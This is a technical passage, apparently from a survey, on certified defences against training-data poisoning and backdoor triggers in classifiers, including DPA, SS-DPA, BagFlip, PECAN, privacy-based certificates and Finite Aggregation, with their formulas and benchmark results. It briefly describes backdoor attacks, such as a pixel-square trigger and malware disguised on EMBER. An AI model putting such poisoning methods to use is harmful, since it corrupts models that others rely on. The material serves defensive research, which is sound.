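Gosch and colleagues address the shortage by generating extra training data within each part. A model trained on the part's few labels predicts labels for other nodes, and the final network also trains on the most confident predictions. To supply extra edges, the model links nodes that it confidently places in the same class. The certificate remains valid because the predictions depend only on the part's own data and the trusted data. Accuracy typically recovered to between 70% and 80%. The method relies on linked nodes usually belonging to the same class. In tests on artificial graphs, it started to help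 when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class. On the smaller datasets, certificates against combined label and edge poisoning hardly covered a single change.

### How voting is related to median-of-means

With two classes and an odd number of networks, DPA's majority vote is the median of votes coded as 0 and 1, and Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that the two certificates are also the same. In the waiting-time example, 80 of 101 models predicted 15 minutes or less, and the median formula gave a radius of 80 − 51 = 29. With "15 minutes or less" and "more than 15 minutes" as the two classes, DPA's formula gives (80 − 21)/2 = 29.5, which rounds down to 29.

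The median and the plurality vote are equivalent for two classes but can differ for three or more, because labels such as "cat" and "ship" have no natural order. Suppose 101 networks choose among classes 0, 1 and 2, which receive 45, 10 and 46 votes respectively. Class 2 wins the plurality vote, but the median vote is for class 1, the least popular class.

Median-of-means is a special case of certified regression, in which the defender trains a model on each block and takes the median of the models' predictions. If every model ignores its input and predicts the average of its training targets, this median is exactly the median-of-means estimate. The clinic's three blocks had averages of 10, 9 and 11. All three are at most 11, so the radius for the statement "the estimate is at most 11" is 3 − 2 = 1. Changing one waiting time to 8,000 moved the estimate to 11, which is within this bound.

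Median-of-means guarantees that the estimate is close to the true mean, provided that the draws are independent and the variance is finite. DPA and certified regression, which combine trained models instead of averages, guarantee only that poisoning won't change the answer, or won't push it past a chosen limit, so they need no assumption about the distribution of the data. Training on small blocks can reduce both the measured accuracy and the vote gap, and no theorem guarantees that either will be large.

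Partition aggregation has the same limit on block size as median-of-means. A unanimous vote of k networks gives a certified radius of about k/2, so certifying against insertions equal to 1% of the data requires blocks of fewer than 50 examples, however large the dataset is.

### Certified regression in practice

Users of a numerical prediction usually care about errors in both directions, so Hammoudeh and Lowd certify each side separately and take the smaller radius. Suppose that of 101 models, 5 predict a wait below 10 minutes, 80 predict between 10 and 20, and 16 predict more than 20. For the upper limit, 85 models predict 20 minutes or less, so the radius is 85 − 51 = 34. For the lower limit, 96 models predict at least 10 minutes, so the radius is 96 − 51 = 45. An attacker can therefore change any 34 models and the median will stay between 10 and 20 minutes.

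They also show how to improve on the assumption that one change is enough to overturn a model. If each of the 80 models that answered 15 minutes or less needs at least two changes to its training data before its answer rises above 15 minutes, the radius rises from 29 to 59, because the attacker needs at least 60 changes to overturn 30 models. To show that a model survives any single deletion, the defender retrains it with each training example left out in turn and checks that the prediction stays at 15 minutes or less.

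This check covers only deletions, but it is still useful against poisoners, who mostly insert data. If the attacker has only inserted examples, deleting them recovers the clean dataset, so a certificate against deletions computed on the poisoned data also covers the clean data.

The headline results from 2022, which certified 50% of predictions at 1% corruption and 30% at 4%, come from methods other than plain splitting. Hammoudeh and Lowd reached the first figure on house prices in Ames, Iowa, and on life expectancy. A certified house price had to stay within 15% of the true one, and a certified life expectancy within three years. The models used overlapping training data and the two-change refinement, so this result applies to deletions. The 4% result, for house prices only, used no splitting. It came from a nearest-neighbour method that predicts the median price of the most similar houses,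 so an inserted house can displace only one neighbour.

On these tabular datasets, the share of predictions the ensembles got right within the chosen limits was also up to 28% lower with the finest split than with training on all the data. Image classifiers lose less accuracy, because developers can enlarge a small part by cropping and flipping its images or start from features that another network has already learned.

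### A derandomized form of smoothing

Levine and Feizi don't mention median-of-means in their paper or its appendices. They present DPA as related to two other methods, one of which is a kind of randomized smoothing.

That method is randomized ablation, which they had developed against attacks that change a few pixels of a test image. The defender makes many copies of the image, blanks out most of the pixels in each copy at random, and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. Blanking a pixel works better than replacing it with a random value, because the classifier can distinguish genuine pixels from blanked ones. On ImageNet, the median certificate covered 16 changed pixels, compared with one for an earlier method that used random values. DPA applies the same idea to the training set by training each network on a small amount of unaltered data, whereas RAB trains every network on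 the full dataset with noise added throughout.

A direct translation would train each network on its own random sample of the data. Take a training set of 60,000 labels, samples of 50 labels each, and an attacker who flips 200. A random sample contains at least one flipped label with probability

1 − C(59,800, 50)/C(60,000, 50) ≈ 0.154,

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With 1,200 separate parts of 50, the attacker can reach at most 200 of them, a share of 0.167. The winner needs a lead of twice that share, so the lead has to be 33.3% of the votes instead of 30.8%. In exchange for this slightly stricter requirement, the defender gets an exact certificate from 1,200 networks. The random version would reach its 30.8% only with infinitely many networks. With a realistic number, the defender would have to add a margin for sampling error, and each extra vote would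 cost another training run.

The other relative is subset aggregation, or subagging, an older technique in which many models train on random subsets of the data to improve accuracy. The subsets should be large for this purpose, and one standard recommendation is half of the data. A single poisoned example would then reach half of the models, so no certificate would be possible. DPA uses far smaller subsets than are good for accuracy, in order to limit how many votes one example can influence.

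### Label flips and SS-DPA

If the attacker can change labels but not images, the defender can trust the images and let every network use all of them, along with only the labels in its own part of the training set. Levine and Feizi call this version SS-DPA, for semi-supervised DPA, because each network learns from many unlabelled examples and a few labelled ones.

The defender first trains one shared network on the unlabelled images to extract features. For MNIST, the network learned to predict how far an image had been rotated, and for CIFAR-10, to recognize when two altered pictures came from the same original. Neither task needs labels, so flipped labels can't influence the features. The defender then trains a small classifier on these features for each part, using that part's labels, and takes the vote as in DPA. The formula for the radius is the same, but the radius now counts label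 flips, each of which changes exactly one part.

If the defender trusts the images, the hash is also unnecessary. The defender can sort all the images by their pixel values and assign them to the parts in turn, which gives parts of equal size. An attacker who changes only labels can't alter this order. On MNIST with 3,000 parts, the median radius was 645 flips with sorting and 606 with hashing. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, the gap was smaller, with 392 flips for sorting and 387 for hashing.

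The proof for SS-DPA applies to any deterministic training procedure, including one that trains a deep network on each part, whereas the smoothing method of Rosenfeld and colleagues needs a linear final classifier.

### What DPA certified in 2020

Levine and Feizi tested DPA and SS-DPA on MNIST, CIFAR-10, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs with 43 classes and 39,209 training images. The median radius in the table is the number of insertions and deletions (for DPA) or label flips (for SS-DPA) at which certified accuracy is 50%.

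| Dataset and method | Parts | Examples per part | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DPA | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, DPA | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, DPA | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, DPA | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, DPA | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB, DPA | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
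| MNIST, SS-DPA | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10, SS-DPA | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, SS-DPA | 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10, SS-DPA | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

On MNIST, voting makes up for very weak networks. Each network trained on 20 images and was right only half the time, but the wrong votes were spread over the nine other digits, so the right digit usually won. The median radius of 509 is about 0.8% of the training set.

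CIFAR-10 is much harder to learn from small samples. With 50 parts, the median radius was 9, or 0.018% of the training set, and the vote was right on only 70% of test images even without an attack. Using 250 parts raised the largest possible radius from 25 to 125, but the networks became so inaccurate that the median radius fell from 9 to 5. With 1,000 parts, the ensemble was wrong on more than half of the test images, so certified accuracy was below 50% at every radius.

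The SS-DPA rows for CIFAR-10 show how much of this was due to poor features. With 50 labels per part and features learned from all the images, a single network was right 76% of the time, against 23% in DPA. The median radius was 392 label flips, against 175 for Rosenfeld and colleagues' method. With 50 and 250 parts, the median radius was at or just below the largest value the formula allows, so the number of parts limited it more than the networks' accuracy did. The certificate assumes that the attacker never touched an image, because a stamped or inserted image would pass through the shared feature network and could affect every vote.

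Later work has targeted two weaknesses of this scheme. The first is that it can require many networks. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that a defender may have to train and store thousands of them and run them all for each prediction. The second is that the unit-cost assumption is pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many label flips each network can withstand. With 10 parts on CIFAR-10, their method certified up to 26.5% more flips in the median than the vote count alone certifies with 1,000 parts.

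## Can one certificate cover both poisoned training data and a trigger in the input?

A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the test input, but RAB and DPA certify only against the change to the training data. The white square may fool even a model trained on clean data, so the defender needs promise (c), which covers both changes at once.

Two separate certificates, one against poisoning and one against changes to the input, do not rule out an attack that combines the two. Suppose DPA trains five networks, and four classify a plain 7 as 7 while one classifies it as 1. An attacker who inserts one training image can change one vote, which leaves 7 ahead by 3 to 2. Suppose also that the white square can change the vote of only one of the four networks. The square alone then also leaves 7 ahead by 3 to 2, so both certificates are correct. But if the attacker poisons one network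 and changes another's vote with the square, 1 wins by 3 to 2.

In the notation of the three promises, the first certificate proves A(D′, x) = A(D, x) and the second proves A(D, x′) = A(D, x). Neither covers A(D′, x′), the prediction that the attacker wants to change. An input certificate for the poisoned model would cover it only if combined with a poisoning certificate for the plain 7, which the defender can't compute because they have only the stamped 7.

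### BagFlip: random subsets and random flips

In BagFlip, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, the defender randomizes the training data and the test input together. Each vote takes three steps:

1. Draw k training examples at random, with replacement.
2. Go through every feature of these examples and of the test input. Keep it with probability a, and otherwise switch it to another of its possible values.
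3. Train a model on the noisy subset and run it on the noisy input.

Each feature must take one of a few values, so the defender first converts MNIST pixels to black or white. The certificate covers an attacker who changes up to s features in the test input and in each of up to r training examples. If the attacker may also change labels, the defender adds the same noise to the labels. The certificate does not cover inserted or deleted examples.

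Using subsets is the main improvement on the method of Wang and colleagues, who added similar noise to the whole training set. If an attacker alters 0.5% of the training set and each subset has k = 100 examples, about 61% of the subsets contain no altered examples.

The certificate comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, as in ordinary smoothing. The defender ranks the possible outcomes of the noise by their likelihood ratio, here the probability of an outcome before the attack divided by its probability after it. If features have two values, an outcome that differs from the clean data in Δ features and from the attacked data in Δ′ features has the ratio

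((1 − a)/a)^(Δ − Δ′).

Many outcomes share the same ratio, so the defender can handle them as one group. Take two training images and a test image of one pixel each, with k = 1 and a = 0.8. The attacker flips the pixel in one training image and in the test image. Half the time the defender draws the untouched training image, which gives a ratio of 1. Otherwise the noisy training pixel has a ratio of 4 if it matches the original and 1/4 if it doesn't. The noisy test pixel also has a ratio of 4 or 1/4. Multiplying the two ratios gives five groups:

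| Likelihood ratio | Probability before the attack | Probability after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1/4 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1/16 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Suppose the models predict 7 with probability 0.95 before the attack. In the worst case, these predictions fill the groups with the highest ratios, whose probabilities shrink the most. The first three groups have a total probability of 0.88 before the attack and 0.28 after it. The remaining 0.07 comes from the group with ratio 1/4 and grows to 0.28. The probability of predicting 7 is therefore at least 0.56 after the attack, so 7 remains the majority prediction.

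Either change alone would have left a probability of at least 0.80. If the starting probability is 0.93, either change alone leaves 0.72, but both together leave 0.48, so the separate certificates hold and the joint one fails.

A real dataset has far too many outcomes to list, but the number of groups grows only in proportion to k²d, where d is the number of features. Zhang and colleagues reduce this number further by assuming the attack succeeds on every subset with many altered examples. With k = 150 and 0.5% of the data altered, subsets with more than six altered examples have a total probability of about 0.001%.

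Their 2022 experiments used 1,000 models and an error rate of 0.001. The table shows results for three two-class tasks in which the attacker could change one feature per image or, in the first task, a training label instead.

| Task | Features kept | Ordinary accuracy | Certified against the trigger alone | Certified against trigger and poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 95% | 97% | 81% | 60% at 0.5% of images altered, 0% at 1% |
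| MNIST, 0s and 1s | 70% | 99.5% | 98% | 96% at 1.5%, 92% at 3% |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplanes and birds | 70% | 72% | 41% | 35% at 0.1%, 29% at 0.2% |

Zhang and colleagues compare the first row with Wang and colleagues' 36%, but that method trained on only 100 images, while BagFlip trained on 13,007. They compare the other two rows with RAB, which certified 74% of the 0s and 1s against the trigger alone and nothing in the remaining columns. RAB's limit is an L2 norm, so it also covers faint changes spread over many pixels, which BagFlip's one-pixel limit excludes. The training data for these two tasks already had a backdoor in 10% of the images. Certificates for 3% poisoning can't cover the difference between that data and the clean data, so the scores measure how stable the vote was, not whether BagFlip removed the backdoor.

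The noise helps only against small changes. In a test on all ten MNIST digits without a trigger, BagFlip certified 46% of test images when the attacker could change one pixel in 1% of the training images, while using random subsets without noise certified none. When the attacker could change eight or more pixels per image, using subsets without noise did better. BagFlip's results with triggers cover at most one changed feature, so they don't apply to the four-pixel white square. On the full CIFAR-10 and on EMBER, a malware dataset, BagFlip could certify almost nothing against backdoors.

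### PECAN: counting uncertified votes as lost

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023), the next method by the same group, needs no noise or sampling. The defender splits the data and trains one network per part, as in DPA, then tries to certify each network's answer against changes to the input.

Any method that certifies a single network can be used here. CROWN-IBP, the one Zhang and colleagues mostly used, starts from the range of values that each input feature may take and calculates the resulting range for each neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for 7 is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed trigger can change that network's answer. The calculated ranges are wider than necessary, so the method fails to certify some networks whose answer no allowed trigger could change. *FullCert* (2024) applies this kind of calculation to the training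 steps as well as the prediction.

Let N_c be the number of certified votes for the winning class c, N_c′ the number for a rival c′, and U the number of uncertified votes for any class. In the worst case, the trigger turns all U uncertified votes into votes for c′. An attacker who poisons ρ parts can also take ρ certified votes from c and give them to c′. After both steps,

c has at least N_c − ρ votes, and c′ has at most N_c′ + U + ρ.

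Class c still wins if the first number is larger, or equal when c wins ties. The certified radius is therefore

ρ = ⌊(N_c − U − max(N_c′ + 1[c′ < c]))/2⌋,

with the maximum over all rivals. If the result is negative, the defender has no certificate even against the trigger alone. If every vote is certified, U = 0 and the formula is the same as DPA's.

In the example with five networks, three certified votes go to 7, one certified vote goes to 1, and one vote is uncertified. The radius is (3 − 1 − 2)/2 = 0, so the certificate covers the square but no poisoning. For the backdoor on 100 images, DPA with 1,001 parts needed 701 networks to answer 7. PECAN also needs each of those 701 votes to be certified against the square.

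Zhang and colleagues' own formula can give too large a radius because it compares the winning class with only one rival, the class with the second-most votes overall. Suppose 13 of 20 networks predict 7 and 3 predict 9, all with certificates, while the other 4 predict 1 without certificates. The formula uses 1 as the rival and gives a radius of 4. But if the attacker poisons four of the networks that predicted 7 and switches both those and the four uncertified networks to 9, then 9 beats 7 by 11 votes to 9. The correct radius is therefore 3. This error can't occur with two classes, but certified accuracies from this formula may be slightly too high on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

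With that caveat, PECAN can be compared with BagFlip on MNIST for a one-pixel trigger. When both used the same type of network, PECAN with 3,000 parts matched BagFlip's ordinary accuracy and certified more test images at every corruption ratio. When BagFlip used the convolutional networks from its original paper, PECAN led only up to a corruption ratio of 0.63%, and between 0.98% and 1.63% only BagFlip certified anything. However, BagFlip's certificates allow only one changed pixel per poisoned image, while PECAN's allow any change, including insertions and deletions. So where PECAN leads, its certificates also give a stronger guarantee, and the certificates that only BagFlip provides at higher ratios cover a much weaker attacker.

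Zhang and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training set into at most 100 parts, so even a unanimous, fully certified vote could cover only about 25 altered images, or 0.05% of the set.

They also ran a real backdoor attack on EMBER, altering 0.1% of its 600,000 training programs and using a trigger of three features to disguise malware as harmless software. DPA and PECAN abstained when their certificate didn't cover the attack. The table gives the results for malware with the trigger.

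| Defence | Wrong | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 33% | – |
| DPA | 34% | 42% | 24% |
| CROWN-IBP on one network | 7% | 29% | 64% |
| PECAN | 2% | 29% | 68% |
| Splitting features instead of examples | 1% | 34% | 65% |

The DPA row shows how promises (b) and (c) differ in practice. DPA's certificates covered the poisoning, so an ensemble trained on clean data would have given the same wrong answer for that 34% of the malware. Some of it may have been misclassified even without the trigger, and for the rest the trigger caused the error without any help from poisoning.

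PECAN's error rate is low largely because it abstains. When Zhang and colleagues made it answer every time, it was wrong on 25% of the malware, compared with 29% for the best empirical defence. On programs without the trigger, it gave a correct, certified answer for only 42%, whereas an undefended model was right on 98%. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, which splits the features, did slightly better than PECAN against this fixed trigger. But when the attacker used three different triggers, that method's share of correct answers fell to 13%, compared with 37% for PECAN.

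### From privacy to robustness

BagFlip and PECAN each needed a new proof for one combination of training and prediction. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, from May 2026, gives a general way to combine random steps whose individual behaviour is already known.

Differential privacy began as a way to release results from a dataset without revealing whether any one person's record is in it. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs X and X′ and every set B of possible outcomes,

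P(M(X) ∈ B) ≤ e^ε · P(M(X′) ∈ B) + δ.

In the usual definition, neighbouring datasets differ in one record. For a backdoor certificate, X is the clean training set paired with the clean test input, and its neighbours are all the pairs the attacker could produce within the stated limits. If ε and δ are small, the attack can't change the probability of any outcome by much.

One procedure satisfies the inequality for many pairs of ε and δ. Its privacy profile δ(ε) is the smallest δ that works for each ε. If p and q are the outcome distributions for X and X′, then

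δ(ε) = the largest value of ∫ max(p(z) − e^ε q(z), 0) dz over all neighbouring pairs.

The robustness condition follows from applying the privacy inequality twice. Let B first be the event that the model gives the top label, which has probability at least p₁ on clean data. Rearranging the inequality shows that its probability after the attack is at least e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)). The defender may use whichever ε makes this bound largest. Next, let B be the event that the model does not give the runner-up label, whose probability on clean data is at most p₂. After the attack, the runner-up has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)). The prediction is therefore safe if

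max_ε e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max_ε e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

In BagFlip's one-pixel example, the profile is δ = 0.81 at e^ε = 1/4, so the first bound is 4 × (0.95 − 0.81) = 0.56. This equals the figure from the grouping calculation because an exact privacy profile contains the same information as the best tests in the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The condition is equivalent to RAB's condition, β\*(1 − pA) + β\*(pB) > 1.

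The advantage of the profiles is that the defender can combine them. The logarithm of an outcome's likelihood ratio is its privacy loss. If the noise in training and the noise at prediction are independent, the ratios multiply, as 4 × 4 = 16 did in the example, so the losses add. To get the profile of the whole procedure, the defender takes these steps:

1. For each random step, find a pair of simple distributions that are at least as easy to tell apart as any two the attacker could cause.
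2. Calculate the distribution of the privacy loss for each pair, rounded to a grid of values.
3. Convolve these distributions, which gives the distribution of the total loss L.
4. Calculate δ(ε) as the average of max(1 − e^(ε − L), 0).

Standard privacy software does steps 2 to 4 numerically, and privacy researchers have already worked out the pairs for many training methods.

### Private training with a noisy input

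The framework can be applied to DP-SGD, a private version of ordinary neural network training. At each step, the defender includes each training example in the batch with a small probability λ, scales any gradient whose L2 norm exceeds a limit C down to norm C, sums the gradients, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation Cσ. An example can affect a step only if it is in the batch, and then it can change the sum by at most C.

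If the attacker inserts r₊ examples and deletes r₋, the pair of distributions for one step, in units of C, is

P = Σᵢ C(r₋, i) λⁱ(1 − λ)^(r₋ − i) N(i, σ²),
Q = Σⱼ C(r₊, j) λʲ(1 − λ)^(r₊ − j) N(−j, σ²),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Each sum runs over how many of the attacker's examples happen to be in the batch. The defender composes this pair with itself once per training step. For the trigger, the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σₓ to the test input and composes the result with one more pair, N(0, σₓ²) and N(s, σₓ²), where s is the largest allowed L2 norm of the trigger.

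To cover R insertions and deletions in total, the defender checks the robustness condition separately for each of the R + 1 ways to split R between the two. Using a single profile for every split would give a weaker certificate. The calculation also corrects a 2023 certificate for DP-SGD by Liu and colleagues, which assumed that R changed examples could move the gradient sum no further than one changed example could.

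The experiments used σ = 3 and batches of about 128 images. At these settings, each step behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise, which allows a rough calculation. Eight passes through CIFAR-10 take about 3,125 steps, and the condition becomes approximately

√((0.048R)² + (s/σₓ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p₁).

If 99% of the trained models agree, the right-hand side is 2.33, and the certificate covers about 48 inserted or deleted images when there is no trigger. A trigger with an L2 norm of 2σₓ reduces this to about 24.

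### DPA with a noisy input

The other use treats DPA as a random procedure. The defender picks one of N parts at random, takes the network trained on it, and runs that network on a noisy copy of the test input. An attacker who changes R parts has a chance of R/N of controlling the chosen network completely. Otherwise only the trigger matters. If δ_b is the privacy profile of the input noise, the profile of the whole procedure is

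δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N)·δ_b(ε).

For Gaussian noise, the top label then keeps a probability of at least

(1 − R/N)·Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − R/N)) − s/σₓ).

The formula assumes that every poisoned network had been answering correctly, so all the original mistakes are among the remaining networks, and that the trigger then causes as many errors in those networks as is possible given the noise. With N = 100 and p₁ = 0.9, the defender can certify triggers with an L2 norm up to 1.28σₓ if there is no poisoning and up to 1.08σₓ with ten inserted images.

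The theorem counts a substituted training example as one change, but with DPA's hash the defender has to count it as two.

PECAN discounts a network entirely if it can't certify the network's answer, whereas here a network that is right on most noisy copies still contributes to p₁. The noise also works with networks too large for CROWN-IBP. However, the defender has to estimate p₁ by sampling, which PECAN doesn't require.

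*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* tests both uses on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For DPA, it splits the training data into 100 parts on CIFAR-10 and 100 or 130 on MNIST. It plots certified accuracy but doesn't list the values. Its DPA and DP-SGD results are directly comparable, since both start from the same network and use the same limits on poisoning and trigger. Neither is directly comparable with BagFlip or PECAN, whose main tests limit the number of changed features instead of the L2 norm of the change. The starting network was pretrained on ImageNet, so the certificates assume that nobody poisoned those photographs.

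These certificates still cover only faint triggers. In the DPA example with ten inserted images, covering the white square would take a σₓ of about 1.85, nearly twice the range from black to white. One MNIST experiment with DP-SGD allowed a trigger with an L2 norm of 0.2, equivalent to the square at a tenth of its full brightness.

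## What do the guarantees cost, and how far have later methods cut the cost?

Most of the certificates described so far come from many networks instead of one. This increases training time and the computation needed for each prediction, and it lowers accuracy. Randomized smoothing and partition aggregation differ in how much they affect each of these.

### Training, prediction and accuracy

Levine and Feizi point out that every network in a RAB ensemble trains on a noisy copy of the whole dataset, so training N networks takes N times as long as training one. Each DPA network trains on only 1/k of the data. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, training all k networks takes about as long in total as training one ordinary network.

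Their 2020 timings allow a rough comparison. One DPA network took 1.49 minutes to train on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and DPA with 50 parts took 75 minutes on the full training set of 50,000. The single-network time suggests that training one network on the full set would take about an hour. A RAB ensemble of 1,000 networks, each trained on the full set, would then need about 1,000 hours, or six weeks on a single GPU (the processor usually used to train neural networks). Weber and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning on only 50 images.

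| Dataset | Parts | Training time per network | Total on one GPU | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1.49 min | 75 min | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 0.58 min | 145 min | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.30 min | 300 min | 45% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 0.33 min | 6.6 hours | 96% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 0.27 min | 13.5 hours | 93% |

The total training time grows with the number of parts because every run has a fixed overhead, which takes up most of the 0.30 minutes when a part holds only 50 images. Five hours is still modest, and the defender can train the networks in parallel.

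Most of the extra computation comes from prediction, because it recurs with every input. With 1,000 parts, the defender has to store 1,000 networks and run all of them on each test image. The same is true of a RAB ensemble of 1,000 networks. For a language model, the computation multiplies again, because the model makes a new prediction for every word or part of a word.

More hardware doesn't recover the accuracy that DPA loses. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into 1,000 parts instead of 50 quadrupled the training time and still lowered accuracy from 70% to 45%. RAB trains its networks on all the data, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about one to four percentage points below that of an undefended model. Training DPA takes little compute, so its main drawbacks are the compute needed for prediction and the lost accuracy.

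### Smaller networks for smaller parts

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, reasoned that a network trained on a small part of the data need not be as large as one trained on all of it. They divided the width of each network's layers by √k, where k is the number of networks. Because the computation in most layers grows with the square of the width, each network needs about 1/k of the computation, and running all k should take about as much computation as running one full-size network.

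The test used ImageNet64×64, which shrinks ImageNet's 1.28 million training images to 64 by 64 pixels. All times are for one GPU.

| Networks | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 5.3 hours | 14 s | 52.5% | – |
| 3 | 3.7 hours | 27 s | 32.9% | 35.9% |
| 4 | 3.3 hours | 30 s | 24.0% | 32.1% |
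| 7 | 3.0 hours | 45 s | 18.6% | 26.0% |
| 9 | 2.9 hours | 56 s | 15.4% | 23.6% |
| 16 | 2.9 hours | 78 s | 10.9% | 18.3% |

The ensembles trained faster than the single network. Prediction with 16 networks took nearly six times as long as with one, instead of 16 times. The saving was limited because computation in the first and last layers grows only in proportion to the width, and the last layer is large when there are 1,000 classes. Wang and Feizi expect a larger saving with wider networks or fewer classes.

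Accuracy is a much bigger problem here. Three networks can certify against at most one inserted image, and using them already lowers accuracy by 17 percentage points. Sixteen networks can certify against at most eight insertions among 1.28 million images, and their vote is right less than a fifth of the time. Nearly all of the loss comes from training each network on less data rather than from using narrower layers. Each network in the ensemble of four had a width of 64, and a network of that width trained on all the data was right 50.7% of the time.

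Accuracy falls less on easier tasks. If a prediction counts as correct whenever the right class is among the top 100 of the 1,000, accuracy falls from 97.0% to 92.7% with three networks and to 83.2% with 16.

Wang and Feizi suggest estimating how many networks a dataset can support by dividing its size by the number of examples one network needs to reach the target accuracy, which they call the data-to-complexity ratio. The defender trains one network on a fraction of the data and checks whether it reaches the target. For a target of about 33% on ImageNet64×64, a third of the data is enough, so the estimate is three networks. The test is quick, since one network from the ensemble of 16 takes about 0.2 hours to train.

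The rule uses one network's accuracy to estimate the accuracy of the vote. This was reasonable on ImageNet64×64, where voting added three to eight percentage points, but the estimate would have been far too low on MNIST, where 3,000 networks that were each right only half the time reached 93% accuracy by voting.

Trusted features can greatly raise the ratio, because each network then needs few labels. Levine and Feizi built a specialized version of SS-DPA for telling 1s from 7s and certified 95.5% of the test images against 5,952 label flips among 13,007 labels. By the usual formula, a radius of 5,952 requires at least 11,904 parts, which leaves about one label per network.

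Wang and Feizi also found that DPA can weaken attacks much larger than its certificates cover. In one test, they put a black 16-by-16-pixel square on 32 training images and changed the labels to the target class. The backdoor worked on 70% of test images with one network and on 23% with 16 networks. With a one-pixel trigger on 1,281 training images, success fell from 67% with one network to 2% with seven. Splitting the data gives each network the same share of poisoned images but fewer of them, and a network seems to need a certain number of examples to learn a trigger. No proof guarantees this protection, and it failed when 384 training images had the larger square. The attack then succeeded over 96% of the time with or without DPA.

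### Random samples

Other methods are designed to certify more with the same amount of data. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) derives a certificate for bagging, an older technique in which each network trains on a random sample of the data. BagFlip is a later method that adds noise to bagging.

Suppose the defender draws s examples with replacement from a training set of n, and the attacker alters r of the n. A sample contains no altered example with probability (1 − r/n)^s, and a network trained on such a sample behaves as it would have without the attack. In the worst case, all the other networks switch from the top class A to the runner-up B. The prediction is therefore safe if

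pA − pB > 2(1 − (1 − r/n)^s).

If 100 of 60,000 training images are altered, about 8% of 50-image samples contain an altered image, so the winning class needs a lead of 16 percentage points. If DPA divides the images into 1,200 parts of about 50, the same attack can change 200 networks, because each altered image may leave one part and enter another. The winning class needs a lead of 33 points in that case.

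Jia and colleagues prove that certifying a larger attack than their method does requires assumptions about how the networks learn. In 2020 they certified 91.1% of MNIST test images against any 100 modified, deleted or inserted training images.

Bagging has the same disadvantage as randomized smoothing, in that the defender has to estimate pA and pB from a sample. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* reports that on CIFAR-10, DPA certified more than 46% of test images against ten poisoned examples and about 34% against 20, while bagging certified less than 40% and less than 25%. But DPA's figures count insertions and deletions, so an altered image counts as two changes, and DPA needs a radius of 20 to cover ten of them. The two methods may therefore perform about equally against altered images.

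Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, replaced the random sampling with a hash, which limits how many networks any one training example can affect. They also certified whole test sets instead of single images, because a real attacker has to choose one poisoned training set for all the images.

For example, suppose five networks classify three images, and each prediction wins by three votes to two. Networks 1, 2 and 3 supply the winning votes for the first image, networks 3, 4 and 5 for the second, and networks 1, 4 and 5 for the third. An attacker who controls one network can change the prediction for any one of the images, so no image can be certified on its own. But no network supplies a winning vote for all three, so at least one prediction must stay the same. Chen and colleagues find the largest number of predictions an attacker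 can change at once by solving an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables are whole numbers.

### Overlapping training sets

Finite Aggregation (2022) is deterministic, like DPA, but trains several networks on each example. The defender uses a hash to split the data into k·d small parts and copies each part into d of the k·d training sets. Each network trains on about 1/k of the data, as in DPA, but there are d times as many networks.

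One inserted image can now change d votes instead of one. The defender gains because they know which d networks share a part, and those networks rarely all vote for the winner. Let c be the winning class and c′ a rival. A network that switches from c to c′ narrows the gap by two votes, a network that switches from a third class to c′ narrows it by one, and a network that already votes for c′ has no further effect. A change to part j can therefore narrow the gap by at most

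Δⱼ = d + (votes for c among the d networks) − (votes for c′ among them).

The prediction is safe from m insertions and deletions if, for every rival c′, the m largest values of Δⱼ add up to no more than

N_c − N_c′ − 1[c′ < c],

where N_c and N_c′ are the vote totals. With d = 1, the largest possible Δⱼ is 2, and the condition becomes DPA's.

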